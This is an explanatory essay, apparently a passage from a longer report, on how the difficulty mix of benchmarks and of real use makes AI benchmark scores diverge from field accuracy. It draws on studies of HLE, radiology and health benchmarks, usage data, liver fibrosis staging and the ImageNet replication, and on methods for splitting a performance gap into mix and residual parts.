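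This kind of filter also lowers the scores of the models used for filtering more than those of other models. Suppose two models each solve half of a pool of questions, and their successes are independent. If designers keep only the questions the first model consistently fails, it scores 0% and the second still scores 50%, although the two are equally able. Some of a later model's gain on such a test may therefore come from having different weaknesses.

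Later models have improved far more than this could explain. GPT-5 scored 25.3% on HLE, and by autumn 2026 the top score on Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard was 54.8%. But the designers had excluded every question that 2024 models found easy, so this score does not imply that the leading model would fail 45% of an employer's ordinary requests.

### Harder questions in place of solved ones

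Designers built HLE because MMLU and similar tests had become too easy to separate the best models. When a test stops being useful, researchers usually move to a harder one, so commonly used benchmarks get harder as models improve. The difficulty of the work people need done may not change at the same rate, or at all.

The mix can also change within a single benchmark. In September 2026 the Center for AI Safety released a new version of HLE-Rolling, an offshoot of HLE that it keeps updating. Scale Labs explains that the makers corrected errors and replaced some easy questions with harder ones they had held back. If a model gets 95% of the removed questions right and 30% of the new ones, replacing a tenth of the test lowers its score by 6.5 points. Comparing scores from before and after such an update therefore requires knowing which version each came from.

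In 2025 the makers also removed questions whose answers were easy to find online. To identify them, they flagged any question that a model answered correctly with a search tool but incorrectly without one, then checked each by hand. This makes sense for a test of knowledge and reasoning, but many deployed systems can search the web, and questions with findable answers are among those they handle best. A test without these questions is therefore harder than the work such systems do.

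### Exams written for people

Benchmark designers can take questions from existing exams instead of writing new ones. The 25 benchmarks that Sun and colleagues analysed include problems from the American competitions AMC and AIME, the Gaokao (China's university entrance exam), the USA Computing Olympiad and medical licensing exams. Examiners chose the difficulty of these questions to separate human candidates. A medical licensing exam has to distinguish candidates who are ready to practise from those who are not, and its mix of questions need not match the mix of problems that patients bring.

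The multiple-choice format adds its own difficulty. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-5 on 175 multiple-choice questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. It got 66.3% right, and 90.9% when the researchers replaced all four wrong options with irrelevant ones. The patient's condition and the image stayed the same, so the gain of about 25 points came from making the wrong options less tempting. A doctor who shows a model a scan does not supply four plausible wrong diagnoses, and the doctor's question may be easier or harder than the exam version.

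Two exam-style tests can also look alike but be hard for different reasons. Without images, GPT-5's accuracy fell 13.3 points on the full *NEJM* set but only 3.7 on the *JAMA* set. A model that reads images poorly would therefore lose much more accuracy on the *NEJM* set. Gu and colleagues object to researchers treating such benchmarks as interchangeable.

### Hard cases chosen on purpose

Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) are unusual in saying openly that their benchmark, *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, has an unrepresentative difficulty mix, and they call it "deliberately spectrum-biased". They wanted to correct the opposite imbalance, because most claims of expert-level AI in radiology came from public chest X-ray collections, which contain mainly common diseases with clear signs.

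Radiologists and trainees from several institutions submitted cases, and two experienced radiologists selected 50. Each case had to reflect a complex situation from regular practice or board exams, and both selectors had to have encountered it within the previous five years. Four board-certified radiologists, four trainees and five AI models named the single most specific diagnosis for each image. A partly correct answer earned half a point.

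| Reader | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Board-certified radiologists | 83% |
| Trainees | 45% |
| GPT-5 | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29% |
| OpenAI o3 | 23% |
| Grok-4 | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1% |

The researchers tested these models in August 2025, and newer ones may do much better. The test was meant to compare the models with specialists on difficult cases, and the models were far behind. GPT-5 misread 70% of those cases, but this does not mean it would misread 70% of a hospital's scans. If such cases made up 5% of the workload, GPT-5's failures on them would lower its overall accuracy by 3.5 points, and the benchmark did not measure its accuracy on the other 95%.

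One of the selection rules made the test easier. Datta and colleagues left out cases with several plausible diagnoses and cases that require laboratory results or a second type of scan. Radiologists meet both, and nobody can settle them from one image. The benchmark is therefore harder than routine work in one respect and simpler in another, and only the accuracy on each kind of case could show which matters more. (Makers of safety tests also select difficult prompts on purpose.)

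### How far benchmarks are from an even spread

Sun and colleagues measured how unevenly 25 existing benchmarks cover the range of difficulty. For each benchmark, they calculated the Wasserstein distance between its item difficulties and an even spread across the 0-to-1 difficulty scale. The distance would be 0.5 if all items were at one end of the scale. Ten benchmarks had a distance of 0.10 or more.

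| Benchmark | Subject | Items | Distance from an even spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | School science | 4,241 | 0.178 |
| MATH-500 | Mathematics | 500 | 0.164 |
| MBPP+ | Short programs | 378 | 0.163 |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 541 | 0.159 |
| MedQA | Medical exams | 1,273 | 0.157 |
| HumanEval | Short programs | 164 | 0.148 |
| AIME24 | Competition mathematics | 30 | 0.077 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | Reproducing research | 45 | 0.036 |

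The other four above the threshold were Minerva-Math and the biology, chemistry and physics parts of MMLU-Pro, at 0.114 to 0.125. Chance can't account for the large distances. Five hundred items drawn at random from an even spread would typically be about 0.014 from that spread, less than a tenth of the figure for MATH-500. Thirty random items would typically be about 0.06 from it, so AIME24's 0.077 is only slightly more than chance would typically produce in a test that small.

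The distance has no direction, so we can't tell from 0.178 alone whether ScienceQA has too many easy items or too many hard ones. We also can't use it to compare how hard different benchmarks are, because the researchers rescaled difficulty separately for each one. The middle of the scale is a very different level of difficulty in a mathematics competition than in a school science test.

Sun and colleagues chose the even spread as a neutral default for evaluators who know nothing about the intended use. Suppose one model leads another by 20 points on the harder half of the scale and ties with it on the easier half, an average lead of 10 points. A test with 70% of its items in the easier half would show a lead of 6 points, and one with 70% in the harder half would show 14. An evaluator who does not know where the lead lies cannot tell which test would overstate it and which would understate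 it. An even spread shows 10 points wherever the lead lies, and the researchers prove that no other mix guarantees this.

The guarantee concerns fairness between regions of difficulty and is not evidence that any company's work is evenly spread across them. The researchers say that an uneven benchmark is fine if it matches its purpose. A help desk whose requests are nearly all easy would do better with a benchmark at a distance of 0.4 from even, skewed toward easy items, than with a perfectly even one.

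A benchmark can also have a coverage gap, a range of difficulty in which it has no items. Eight of the 25 benchmarks had a gap covering at least a tenth of the scale. The widest, 0.217, was in AMC23, which has only 40 items, but HumanEval, with 164 items, had a gap of 0.165. If a model improves only within such a gap, its score can stay the same, and repeating the test would not reveal the improvement. Unevenness and wide gaps often occur in different benchmarks. MATH-500, for example, is far from even, but its widest gap is 0.058.

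### What health benchmarks leave out

Most benchmarks have no record of how their items compare with real demand. Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues (2026), in *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation*, tried to make this comparison for consumer health questions. They collected 20,034 queries from six public benchmarks and removed those that appeared to come from health professionals, leaving 18,707. GPT-5.2 then labelled each query by topic, purpose and kind of patient. Two doctors checked 80 of the queries and found 97% of the labels reasonable.

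The researchers compared the labels with a national survey of visits to doctors' offices in the United States.

| Purpose | Share of benchmark queries | Share of office visits |
|---|---|---|
| Managing a chronic condition | 5.5% | 39% |
| Prevention | 2.7% | 23% |
| New symptoms or problems | 24.2% | 24% |

New problems appear about as often as they should, but chronic conditions appear only a seventh as often as they should. Queries about children and people over 65 made up 11% of the total, although these groups account for more than half of clinical encounters. Laboratory results appeared in 5.2% of queries and text copied from medical records in 0.6%. A person in crisis would use a chatbot through conversation, but only 9 of the 73 queries that mentioned suicidal thoughts came from the newer benchmarks, which include the conversational one.

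The benchmarks contain too little evidence to show whether models do worse on the missing topics, so Rajkomar and colleagues do not claim that they do. Any drop in accuracy depends on the accuracy curve. If a model answered 75% of chronic-care questions and 90% of all others correctly, it would score 89% with the benchmark's share of chronic care and 84% with the share in office visits.

Office visits are also an imperfect estimate of the target mix. People may ask a chatbot about a new rash and a doctor about their insulin dose, in which case chronic care makes up less than 39% of chatbot use. Researchers would have to apply the same labels to real chatbot conversations to find out.

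### Software tasks graded by human time

Human completion time is one of the few difficulty scales that apply both to a benchmark and to people's work. METR grades the tasks in its software benchmark this way, and only about 14% of the tasks in the January 2026 set took people eight hours or more. A company where half of the projects take longer than a day would have a very different mix, but it could at least see the difference by timing its own work.

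The average success rate on these tasks would depend on how many short ones METR included, but a time horizon largely avoids this problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, had a 50% horizon of about two hours. Its developer has also published its success rates by task length on real tasks, which allows a rare comparison between a benchmark and actual use.

### What users choose to hand over

This comparison comes from the January 2026 edition of the *Anthropic Economic Index*, a regular study of how people use Anthropic's models (Anthropic, 2026). It drew on one million conversations from Claude.ai, the company's chat service, and one million exchanges from its API, which businesses use to build Claude into their own software. Most of the data came from Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic used Claude to judge whether each task had succeeded and to estimate how long a person would have needed for it.

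In the API data, success fell from around 60% for tasks under an hour to roughly 45% for tasks of five hours or more. Anthropic's full report puts the 50% point, the task length at which half of tasks succeed, at 3.5 hours. On Claude.ai, success fell so slowly with task length that the 50% point of about 19 hours is an extrapolation.

| Source | Length of task at 50% success |
|---|---|
| METR's benchmark | 2 hours |
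| API use | 3.5 hours |
| Claude.ai use | About 19 hours |

Self-selection probably explains part of the difference. METR gives every model the same tasks, whereas users bring the ones they expect the model to complete. In an office with 1,000 four-hour tasks, for example, a model might complete 80% of the 500 that suit it and 20% of the other 500. If staff handed over 75% of the suitable tasks and 25% of the unsuitable ones, the model would complete 325 of 500, or 65%, compared with 50% if they handed over all 1,000.

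Both percentages are correct, but they measure accuracy on different sets of tasks. The 65% is the office's field accuracy as long as staff choose which tasks to give the model. If managers respond to that figure by sending the model every four-hour task, accuracy falls to 50%, because staff no longer filter out unsuitable work.

Selection can also make success appear to fall less steeply with task length. People may try a ten-minute task even when they doubt it will work, because little is lost if it fails. A ten-hour task takes effort to set up, so they are likely to be choosier. The long tasks in the data would then be more promising than typical long tasks.

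The comparison has other weaknesses, so the data support the direction of the effect much better than its size. On Claude.ai, people can divide a long task into steps and correct mistakes along the way, so the 19-hour figure partly reflects the user's work. The usage data cover many occupations, while METR's tasks are mainly software. Claude may also judge its own work too leniently, and because success declines so slowly with task length, a small error in the judged success rate would move the 50% point by hours.

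The difficulty mix also seems to vary between groups of users. Across countries, Anthropic found that the model succeeded less often where people wrote prompts that take more years of education to understand, and suggested that educated populations attempt harder tasks. The pattern did not hold among US states. In its March report, Anthropic (2026) found that experienced users brought more tasks with such prompts and also succeeded more often. They may have learned which tasks to bring, or people for whom the model worked badly may have stopped using it.

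### Who gets the easy work

Many organisations divide requests among several systems, so each system has its own target mix. For example, a company can answer password requests with a fixed script, send simple questions to a cheap model and keep an expensive model for the rest.

Usage data roughly show this kind of division. According to Anthropic's June report (2026), 54% of sessions in Claude Code, the company's programming tool, used Opus, then its most capable class of model in wide use. The share was 10% in chat and Cowork, a product for delegated office work. In the March report, paying users chose Opus more than average for coding and less than average for tutoring, and this difference was about twice as large among API customers. Price and default settings may explain some of these choices, and coding is not always harder than tutoring, so the figures are only indirect evidence about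 difficulty.

Routing harder tasks to a stronger model can make it look worse in use than a cheaper, weaker one. In the following hypothetical case, 90% of the cheap model's tasks are easy, compared with 30% of the strong model's. The benchmark has equal numbers of easy and hard items.

| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | Benchmark | In use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap model | 95% | 30% | 62.5% | 88.5% |
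| Strong model | 98% | 60% | 79.0% | 71.4% |

The strong model is better at both kinds of task but 17 points less accurate in deployment. A manager who compared only the deployment records might cancel the subscription to the better model. Specialist doctors can look less accurate than general practitioners for a similar reason, since they see the patients whom general practitioners could not diagnose.

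People also change the difficulty mix by choosing which tasks to give a model. If the company gives staff two-thirds of the hard tasks, Model A, the imaginary system from earlier, is left with 400 easy tasks and 200 hard ones. Its accuracy rises from 63.2% on the full set to 78.7% on the tasks it keeps, but the company needs some way to recognise the hard tasks in advance. Accuracy falls instead when people do the routine work themselves and consult a model only when they are stuck. Datta and colleagues surveyed ten radiologists and trainees and found that many used consumer chatbots for help with difficult scans. For those users, a benchmark of hard cases may be closer to the target mix than a collection of ordinary X-rays.

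### A mix that moves

People give better models harder work. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studies the use of Codex, OpenAI's tool for delegating programming and other tasks. In the first half of 2026, the share of individual users who gave it at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours grew nearly tenfold.

The figure counts users, not requests, so the share of long tasks in all requests may have grown by less. If 1% of requests are long, someone who submits 10 has a 10% chance of including a long one, and someone who submits 50 has a 39% chance. Heavier use could produce part of the increase even if the mix stayed the same. The number of active users grew more than fivefold over the same months, and it grew fastest outside software development, so the later figures describe a different group of people.

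Field accuracy can fall while a model improves. Suppose a model gets 98% of easy tasks and 40% of hard tasks right. If 30% of its tasks are hard, its field accuracy is 80.6%. A new version gets 99% of easy tasks and 55% of hard tasks right, but users respond by making half of their requests hard, and field accuracy drops to 77%. Anthropic likewise warns that its own chart of success by task length might show no improvement for a stronger model, because users bring it more demanding versions of the same tasks.

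The subjects people ask about also vary by day of the week and time of year. Anthropic reports that personal conversations rose from around 35% of chat and Cowork use on weekdays to almost 50% at weekends. On 14 April, just before the US filing deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May. An evaluator who samples one week of requests may get a poor estimate of the year's mix.

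### Why users meet a model's weak areas

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) gives a mathematical reason why users may see more errors than a test suggests. "Jagged" describes systems that do very well on one request and fail on another that looks similar. Gans represents tasks as points on a line. The AI has the correct answer at some points and estimates the answers in between. Its expected error is zero at the points where it has the answer and largest halfway between neighboring ones.

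The known points are like the pylons of a bridge whose spans alternate between 2 and 8 metres. An engineer who averages the spans gets 5 metres. But someone walking across spends 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span weighted by distance walked is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. A user who needed the weighted average to be below 6 metres would wrongly trust the bridge based on the engineer's figure.

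In the formal version, a task at distance d from the left end of a gap of length X has an expected squared error of d(X − d)/X. Averaged over the whole gap, this is X/6, so longer gaps have proportionally larger errors. A task that is equally likely to fall anywhere on the line lands in a gap with an average length of

m(1 + s²/m²),

where m is the ordinary average gap and s is the standard deviation. For the bridge, m is 5 and s is 3, which gives 6.8. If all gaps were equal, s would be zero and the paradox would disappear.

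In his baseline case, Gans scatters the known points at random with an average density of λ per unit of length. The mean and standard deviation of the gaps are then both 1/λ, so the average gap that a user meets is 2/λ. A calculation based on the average gap predicts an error of 1/(6λ), while users experience 1/(3λ), twice as much. Doubling the density of known points halves both errors but leaves the ratio between them unchanged, so a larger model would be more accurate everywhere but no less jagged.

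The doubling applies only to a benchmark that gives every gap equal weight, however many tasks fall in it. A benchmark that drew tasks in the same proportions as users would measure their experience correctly, and one that concentrates on weak areas, like HLE, would exaggerate the errors. The error is measured as the squared distance from the correct value, so twice the error does not mean twice as many wrong answers. Gans does not test any of this on data, and shows only that benchmark results can differ from users' experience even when the items have no flaws.

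It also assumes that users cannot see the weak areas, which is the opposite of the self-selection in Anthropic's data. In the bridge example, the expected error is 5/6, or 0.83, if each span counts once. It is 6.8/6, or 1.13, for a user who can't tell the spans apart, and 2/6, or 0.33, for a user who sees the pylons and crosses only the short spans. The benchmark figure therefore understates the first user's error and overstates the second's. Gans argues that people are slow to learn where a model is reliable when tasks vary in many ways, so new users and people doing new kinds of work are more likely to be in the first user's position.

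### Which way each process pushes the score

The directions below assume that accuracy falls as difficulty rises and that nothing else differs between the benchmark and use.

| Where | Selection process | Benchmark score compared with field accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Designers keep questions that models failed | Below |
| Benchmark | Designers replace solved questions with harder ones | Below |
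| Benchmark | Experts pick difficult cases | Below |
| Benchmark | Designers collect common cases with clear signs | Above |
| Benchmark | Designers leave out ambiguous cases | Above |
| Benchmark | Designers reuse an exam written for people | Either |
| Benchmark | Strong and weak areas count equally, but more tasks fall in the weak ones | Above |
| Use | People hand over what they expect to work | Below |
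| Use | The system passes hard cases to people | Below |
| Use | Rules or cheaper systems take the easy cases first | Above for the system that gets the rest |
| Use | People consult the system only when they are stuck | Above |
| Use | People bring harder work as models improve | Moves towards above |

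## How much of the gap the difficulty mix explains

An evaluator who knows that designers kept hard questions, or that users hand over easy work, can predict the direction of the gap between benchmark and field accuracy but not its size. To calculate how much of the gap the difficulty mix explains, the evaluator needs the system's benchmark accuracy at each difficulty level, the share of deployment tasks at each level, and the system's measured accuracy in deployment.

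### Splitting a gap in two

The hypothetical Model A scored 86.4% on its benchmark, and its accuracy at each difficulty level predicted a score of 63.2% on a company's harder work. Suppose the company now checks a sample of that work and finds that the model does slightly worse than on benchmark items of the same difficulty.

| | Easy | Hard | With the benchmark's mix | With the company's mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
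| Accuracy on benchmark items | 98% | 40% | 86.4% | 63.2% |
| Accuracy on company tasks | 96% | 30% | 82.8% | 56.4% |

Field accuracy is 56.4%, 30 points below the benchmark score. Changing only the difficulty mix (along the top row) lowers accuracy by 23.2 points. Then changing only the tasks within each stratum (down the last column) lowers it by another 6.8 points, which is the residual gap. Epidemiologists call the first step standardisation. They recalculate one group's overall result using the other group's mix, then take the difference from the original result.

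The order of the steps affects the answer. Going down first and then along gives a mix effect of 26.4 points and a residual gap of 3.6, so the mix explains 88% of the gap instead of the 77% found with the other order. The model's extra failures are mostly on hard tasks, so they count for more in a mix with many hard tasks.

### When the two sets only partly overlap

Standardisation fails if the company has a kind of task that the benchmark lacks, because there is no benchmark accuracy for that kind to reweight. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) deals with this by comparing accuracy only on the kinds of task that appear in both.

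Let P be the mix of cases in the original data and Q the mix in the new data. Let r_P(x) and r_Q(x) be the system's accuracy on cases of kind x in each, and write P(r) for the average of r over the mix P. Cai and colleagues define a shared mix S, in which the share of each kind of case is proportional to

p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)),

where p(x) and q(x) are its shares in P and Q. A kind of case has a large share of S only if it is common in both. The fall in accuracy is then the sum of three terms:

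P(r_P) − Q(r_Q) = [P(r_P) − S(r_P)] + [S(r_P) − S(r_Q)] + [S(r_Q) − Q(r_Q)].

The first term measures the effect of moving from the original data's mix to the shared mix, and the third measures the effect of moving from the shared mix to the new data's mix. The second term keeps the mix fixed and measures the residual gap. For Model A, the shared mix is 64% easy and 36% hard, and the three terms are 9.3, 4.9 and 15.8 points. The change in mix therefore accounts for 9.3 + 15.8 = 25.1 points, which is between the two earlier answers.

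If the company had very hard tasks with no counterpart on the benchmark, those tasks would have no weight in S, and the model's failures on them would add to the last term. A large last term therefore suggests a coverage gap in the benchmark.

The variable x can be a difficulty grade, a long list of characteristics, a learned description of an image or any other label attached to the cases. When x is complicated, Cai and colleagues train a second model to predict whether each case came from the original or the new data. The cases whose source is hardest to predict get the most weight in the shared mix.

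The researchers tested the method on a model that predicts from census data whether a person has a job. Trained in West Virginia, the model was 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland. They had deliberately left out education, which affects employment and tends to be higher in Maryland. The method attributed much of the drop to the middle term. A new model that included education was 70% accurate in Maryland. The drop came from a difference in the mix of people, but it looked like a residual gap because the method had no data on education.

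The split can also depend on how the cases are described. In another test, two neural networks that classified land use from satellite photographs both lost accuracy on later photographs. Cai and colleagues described the same photographs using each network's own internal features. Most of the drop came from the mix for the network trained in the ordinary way, but most of it was residual for the network trained to make the two periods look alike internally.

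### A liver benchmark at a new hospital

*How Far Has AI Come in Liver Fibrosis Staging?* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) used standardisation on a benchmark of magnetic resonance liver scans from 610 patients in China. Liver fibrosis is scarring that pathologists grade from stage 1, the mildest, to stage 4, cirrhosis. The true stages came from tissue samples, and the main task was to tell cirrhosis from the three earlier stages.

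Nine methods came from separate research teams, and the organisers added two standard networks for comparison. The official training set had 360 patients from two hospitals. The organisers tested all 11 methods on 120 more patients from the same hospitals and on 70 patients from a third hospital with a different scanner.

They scored the methods by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the chance that a method scores a randomly chosen patient with the disease higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. On a scale of 0 to 100, guessing scores 50 and a perfect ordering scores 100.

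The stages of the patients without cirrhosis affect AUC, since stage 3 is closer to cirrhosis than stage 1 is. At the original hospitals, 41 of the 57 test patients without cirrhosis were at stage 1, compared with only 5 of 23 at the new hospital. The share of patients with cirrhosis does not affect AUC, because every comparison is between one patient with cirrhosis and one without.

Suppose a method ranks a cirrhosis patient above a stage 1 patient 82% of the time, but above a stage 2 or 3 patient only 70% of the time. Its AUC would fall 6 points, from 78.6 with the original hospitals' mix of stages to 72.6 with the new hospital's, even if the scanner and everything else stayed the same.

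To measure this effect, Liu and colleagues reweighted the original hospitals' patients without cirrhosis to match the stages at the new hospital, then recalculated each method's AUC. The difference between the original and reweighted AUCs is the part of the gap due to the mix of stages. The difference between the reweighted AUC and the AUC at the new hospital is the residual gap.

Across the 11 methods, the median fall was 19.6 points. The median part due to stage mix was 6.0 points, and the median residual gap was 13.7 (medians of separate quantities need not add up exactly). The measured mix therefore explains a little under a third of the typical fall.

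The methods differed greatly from one another, as these six show.

| Method's developer | AUC at original hospitals | AUC at new hospital | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai Jiao Tong University, first team | 86.2 | 49.4 | 36.8 |
| University of Nottingham | 83.9 | 54.1 | 29.8 |
| Shanghai Jiao Tong University, second team | 75.1 | 46.8 | 28.3 |
| Shandong University | 80.6 | 61.1 | 19.6 |
| University College London | 81.8 | 78.0 | 3.9 |
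| University of Birmingham | 71.9 | 73.5 | −1.7 |

The residual gaps ranged from −5.3 to 33.3 points. Only the first three methods in the table had a residual gap whose 95% confidence interval excluded zero, because the estimates were imprecise with only 23 patients without cirrhosis at one hospital. The organisers repeated the analysis on 100 training runs of their own networks and found a similar split, with medians of 5.6 points from the mix and 12.6 points residual. These runs used the same patients, so they do not reduce the uncertainty from the small sample.

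### What the residual gap contains

The new hospital differed from the others in its scanner, magnetic field strength, scanning protocol and patients. Because these differences occurred together, the study cannot show how many of the 13.7 points a different scanner would recover.

The original hospitals had two scanners at the same centre with the same field strength. Between these scanners, the methods' AUC differed by a median of 12.2 points, while the AUCs of two radiologists who read the same scans differed by 5.5 and 5.8. This suggests that the methods depend more than radiologists do on how a particular scanner's images look.

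The radiologists also did worse at the new hospital. The one with three years' experience scored 9.8 points lower and the one with eight years' scored 15.2 points lower, and they agreed with each other less often. So part of the methods' drop probably comes from scans that are harder for anyone to read. The median method lost 9.8 points more than the junior radiologist but only 4.4 more than the senior one.

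Case mix may also explain some of the remaining gap. Stage 4 covers every patient with cirrhosis, and the reweighting did not adjust for differences in severity within that stage. If cirrhosis was less advanced at the new hospital, it would have been harder to detect, just as lighter infections were harder to see in the Mozambican samples. The 6.0 points are the effect of the recorded stages only, and a finer record of severity could give a different figure.

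### The ImageNet replication

An older example shows how much the estimate can depend on the measure of difficulty. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set of 10,000 photographs by repeating the steps used to create the original ImageNet test set. They used the same photo-sharing site, photographs from a similar period and closely matched instructions for the people who checked the labels. Models lost 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy on the new set. One of the best fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, about the accuracy of models from five years earlier.

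Each extra point of accuracy on the original test images came with about 1.1 points on the new ones. This is evidence against overfitting as the cause of the gap, because overfitting should have made newer models gain less on the new images than on the old ones. Overfitting had been the obvious explanation because researchers had spent almost a decade tuning models on the original test images.

Recht and colleagues proposed that the new images were slightly harder. Their evidence was selection frequency, the share of crowd workers who picked an image when asked to find pictures of its category. They built three test sets from the same pool of photographs and removed wrongly labelled images from each.

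| How they chose the images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original test | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Selection frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Highest selection frequency | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

Choosing easier images removed the whole drop, so the selection rule had a large effect on the score. But the first row is puzzling, because the original test had an average selection frequency of 0.71 in the same experiment, so the matched set should have been no harder.

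*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found an explanation in how Recht's team matched the images. The team had estimated each image's selection frequency from about ten workers, so the estimates were noisy. The paper compares this to sorting coins. Suppose someone has a pile of two-headed coins and a large pile of fair ones, flips every coin ten times, and keeps the fair coins that land heads each time. Those fair coins have the same record as the two-headed ones, but about half their later flips will be tails.

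Similarly, the pool of new photographs probably contained many that workers found hard to recognise, and some of these got a high selection frequency by luck. The original ImageNet images had already passed a selection for quality, so their high frequencies were more likely to be accurate. Matching on these noisy frequencies therefore put harder images into the new test.

Engstrom and colleagues remeasured the selection frequencies with 40 workers per image and found averages of 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones. They reweighted the new test to match the original's frequencies and calculated how much of the 11.7-point average drop remained.

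| Measure of selection frequency | Drop explained | Drop remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 40 workers | 6.0 points | 5.7 points |
| With a standard correction for noise | 7.1 points | 4.6 points |
| With a model of the true frequencies | 8.1 points | 3.6 points |

Every row used the same photographs and classifiers. The share of the drop that difficulty explained rose from about half to more than two-thirds because the researchers measured difficulty better. Random error in the difficulty measure can leave part of the mix effect in the residual gap. The liver study has a similar problem, since a tissue sample comes from one small part of the liver and can give the wrong stage.

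The remaining 3.6 points (±1.5) could come from overfitting or from other differences between the photographs. But people with enough training do not find the new photographs harder. Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, had five people study ImageNet's 1,000 categories and then label 1,000 images from each test. Since many photographs show more than one object, the researchers accepted any correct label.

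Accuracy on the original and new tests differed by less than one point for each of the five people, while the models lost 5 to 8 points on the new test. This difference is not explained by human scores being too close to a ceiling to fall. The least accurate person got 91.9% of the original images right and lost 0.8 points on the new test, whereas a model that got 95.5% of the original images right lost 5.9 points.

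Both results can be true. Selection frequency measures how readily crowd workers recognise an image, and it predicts where these models fail, but trained people can overcome whatever makes the images hard. The replication is good evidence that a small change in selection can cause most of a large drop in accuracy. Its percentages apply to image classifiers from 2020 and earlier and can't be used to estimate the size of the effect in current systems.

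### When people have to use the answer

Some of the gap between benchmark and real-world performance arises after the model has answered. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez et al., 2026) reanalyses a randomised trial in which members of the public used language models to identify a patient's condition and decide what care to seek. The analysis starts with the models' accuracy at naming the condition in a benchmark format, then moves towards real use one step at a time.

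| Test condition | Accuracy | Fall from previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors write one complete description | 95% | |
| Patients write one message | 83% | 12 points |
| Patients exchange several messages with the model | 64% | 19 points |
| Real users name the condition themselves | 34% | 30 points |

Raman and colleagues call the first two falls, 31 points in total, the task part of the gap, and the last 30 points the outcome part. A better benchmark could measure the task part by including patients' own messages and longer conversations. The outcome part depends on what people do with the model's answers, so a benchmark that scores only those answers cannot measure it.

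This split differs from the one between difficulty mix and residual gap. A message that leaves out a symptom is harder to answer than a complete description, so a difficulty scale based on completeness might explain some of the task part. Reweighting the original items could not, because they were all complete and the benchmark had no items like most of the patients' messages. No reweighting of the model's answers could recover the outcome part.

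The split into 12 and 19 points depends on the order of the steps, as it did for Model A, but the total of 31 does not. Raman and colleagues present the case as an illustration, and it covers only one trial. Even in that trial, the gap was much smaller for choosing the right kind of care, where accuracy fell from 56% to 44%.

### Does the ranking survive?

A benchmark that overstates field accuracy can still be useful if it ranks systems correctly, because someone who has already decided to use a model may only need to know which is best. A ranking does not help someone decide whether any model is good enough. In the healthcare trial, people who used a language model did no better than people who did not, and a ranking of the models would not have shown that.

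The ImageNet replication is the best evidence for the defence, because the order of the models hardly changed on the new images. The first-place model fell to third, the fourth rose to first, and the 21st, 30th and 64th kept their places.

Recht and colleagues show how a change in difficulty could produce this pattern. As in the simplest item response model, the chance of a correct answer depends on a model's skill s minus an image's difficulty τ. Here it is Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative bell curve. If the difficulties in a test follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, a model's accuracy on that test is

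Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)).

A higher μ lowers every model's accuracy but cannot change their ranking. If σ is 1, raising μ by 0.5 lowers one model's accuracy from 80% to about 69% and another's from 60% to 46%. Recht and colleagues offer the formula as an illustration, not as the true explanation.

Rankings hold up less well when the type of task changes. Kim and Yoon (2025), in *Questioning Our Questions*, collected 702 evaluations of 85 language models from 168 studies of clinical tasks and compared them with the models' scores on 15 benchmarks. MedQA predicted the clinical results best, with a rank correlation of 0.59, and the lowest correlation was 0.30. The medical benchmarks correlated much more strongly with one another, at 0.79 on average.

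Kendall's tau, another measure of rank agreement, was 0.52 for MedQA. Leaving ties aside, MedQA and the clinical evaluation therefore ranked two models in the same order about 76% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. That level of agreement is useful for drawing up a shortlist but weak support for choosing between two close competitors.

Even 0.59 may overstate how well MedQA predicts performance in real care. Two-thirds of the clinical evaluations were also multiple-choice, and many used quizzes or board exam questions. Kim and Yoon found weaker correlations for communicating with patients and extracting information from records. But the clinical tasks compared fewer than four models on average, and noise in such small comparisons can make a correlation look lower than it is.

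In the liver benchmark, the method with the highest AUC at the original hospitals came tenth out of 11 at the new one, and the method that had been last came second. The rank correlation between the two orders, calculated from the published AUCs, is −0.15. The new hospital had only 70 patients, so chance must account for some of the change, but the original ranking would have been almost no help to a buyer there.

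Even when the overall ranking of models holds on new data, it can reverse on some of the cases. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched for these reversals with a method called OODSelect. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models on each of several tasks and measured every model's accuracy on familiar data and on data from a new source. A program then searched for the subset of new cases on which accuracy was most negatively correlated with accuracy on the familiar data, so that models that did better on the familiar data tended to do worse on the subset.

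For chest X-rays, the correlation over all the new data was 0.86, so models that did better at the original hospitals generally did better at the new one. On a subset of 55,000 of the new X-rays, the correlation was −0.60. The table gives the size of the largest subset found with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower.

| New data | Cases | Largest reversed subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
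| Online comments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tissue slides from one hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Everyday objects | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Wildlife photographs | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| Sketches | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

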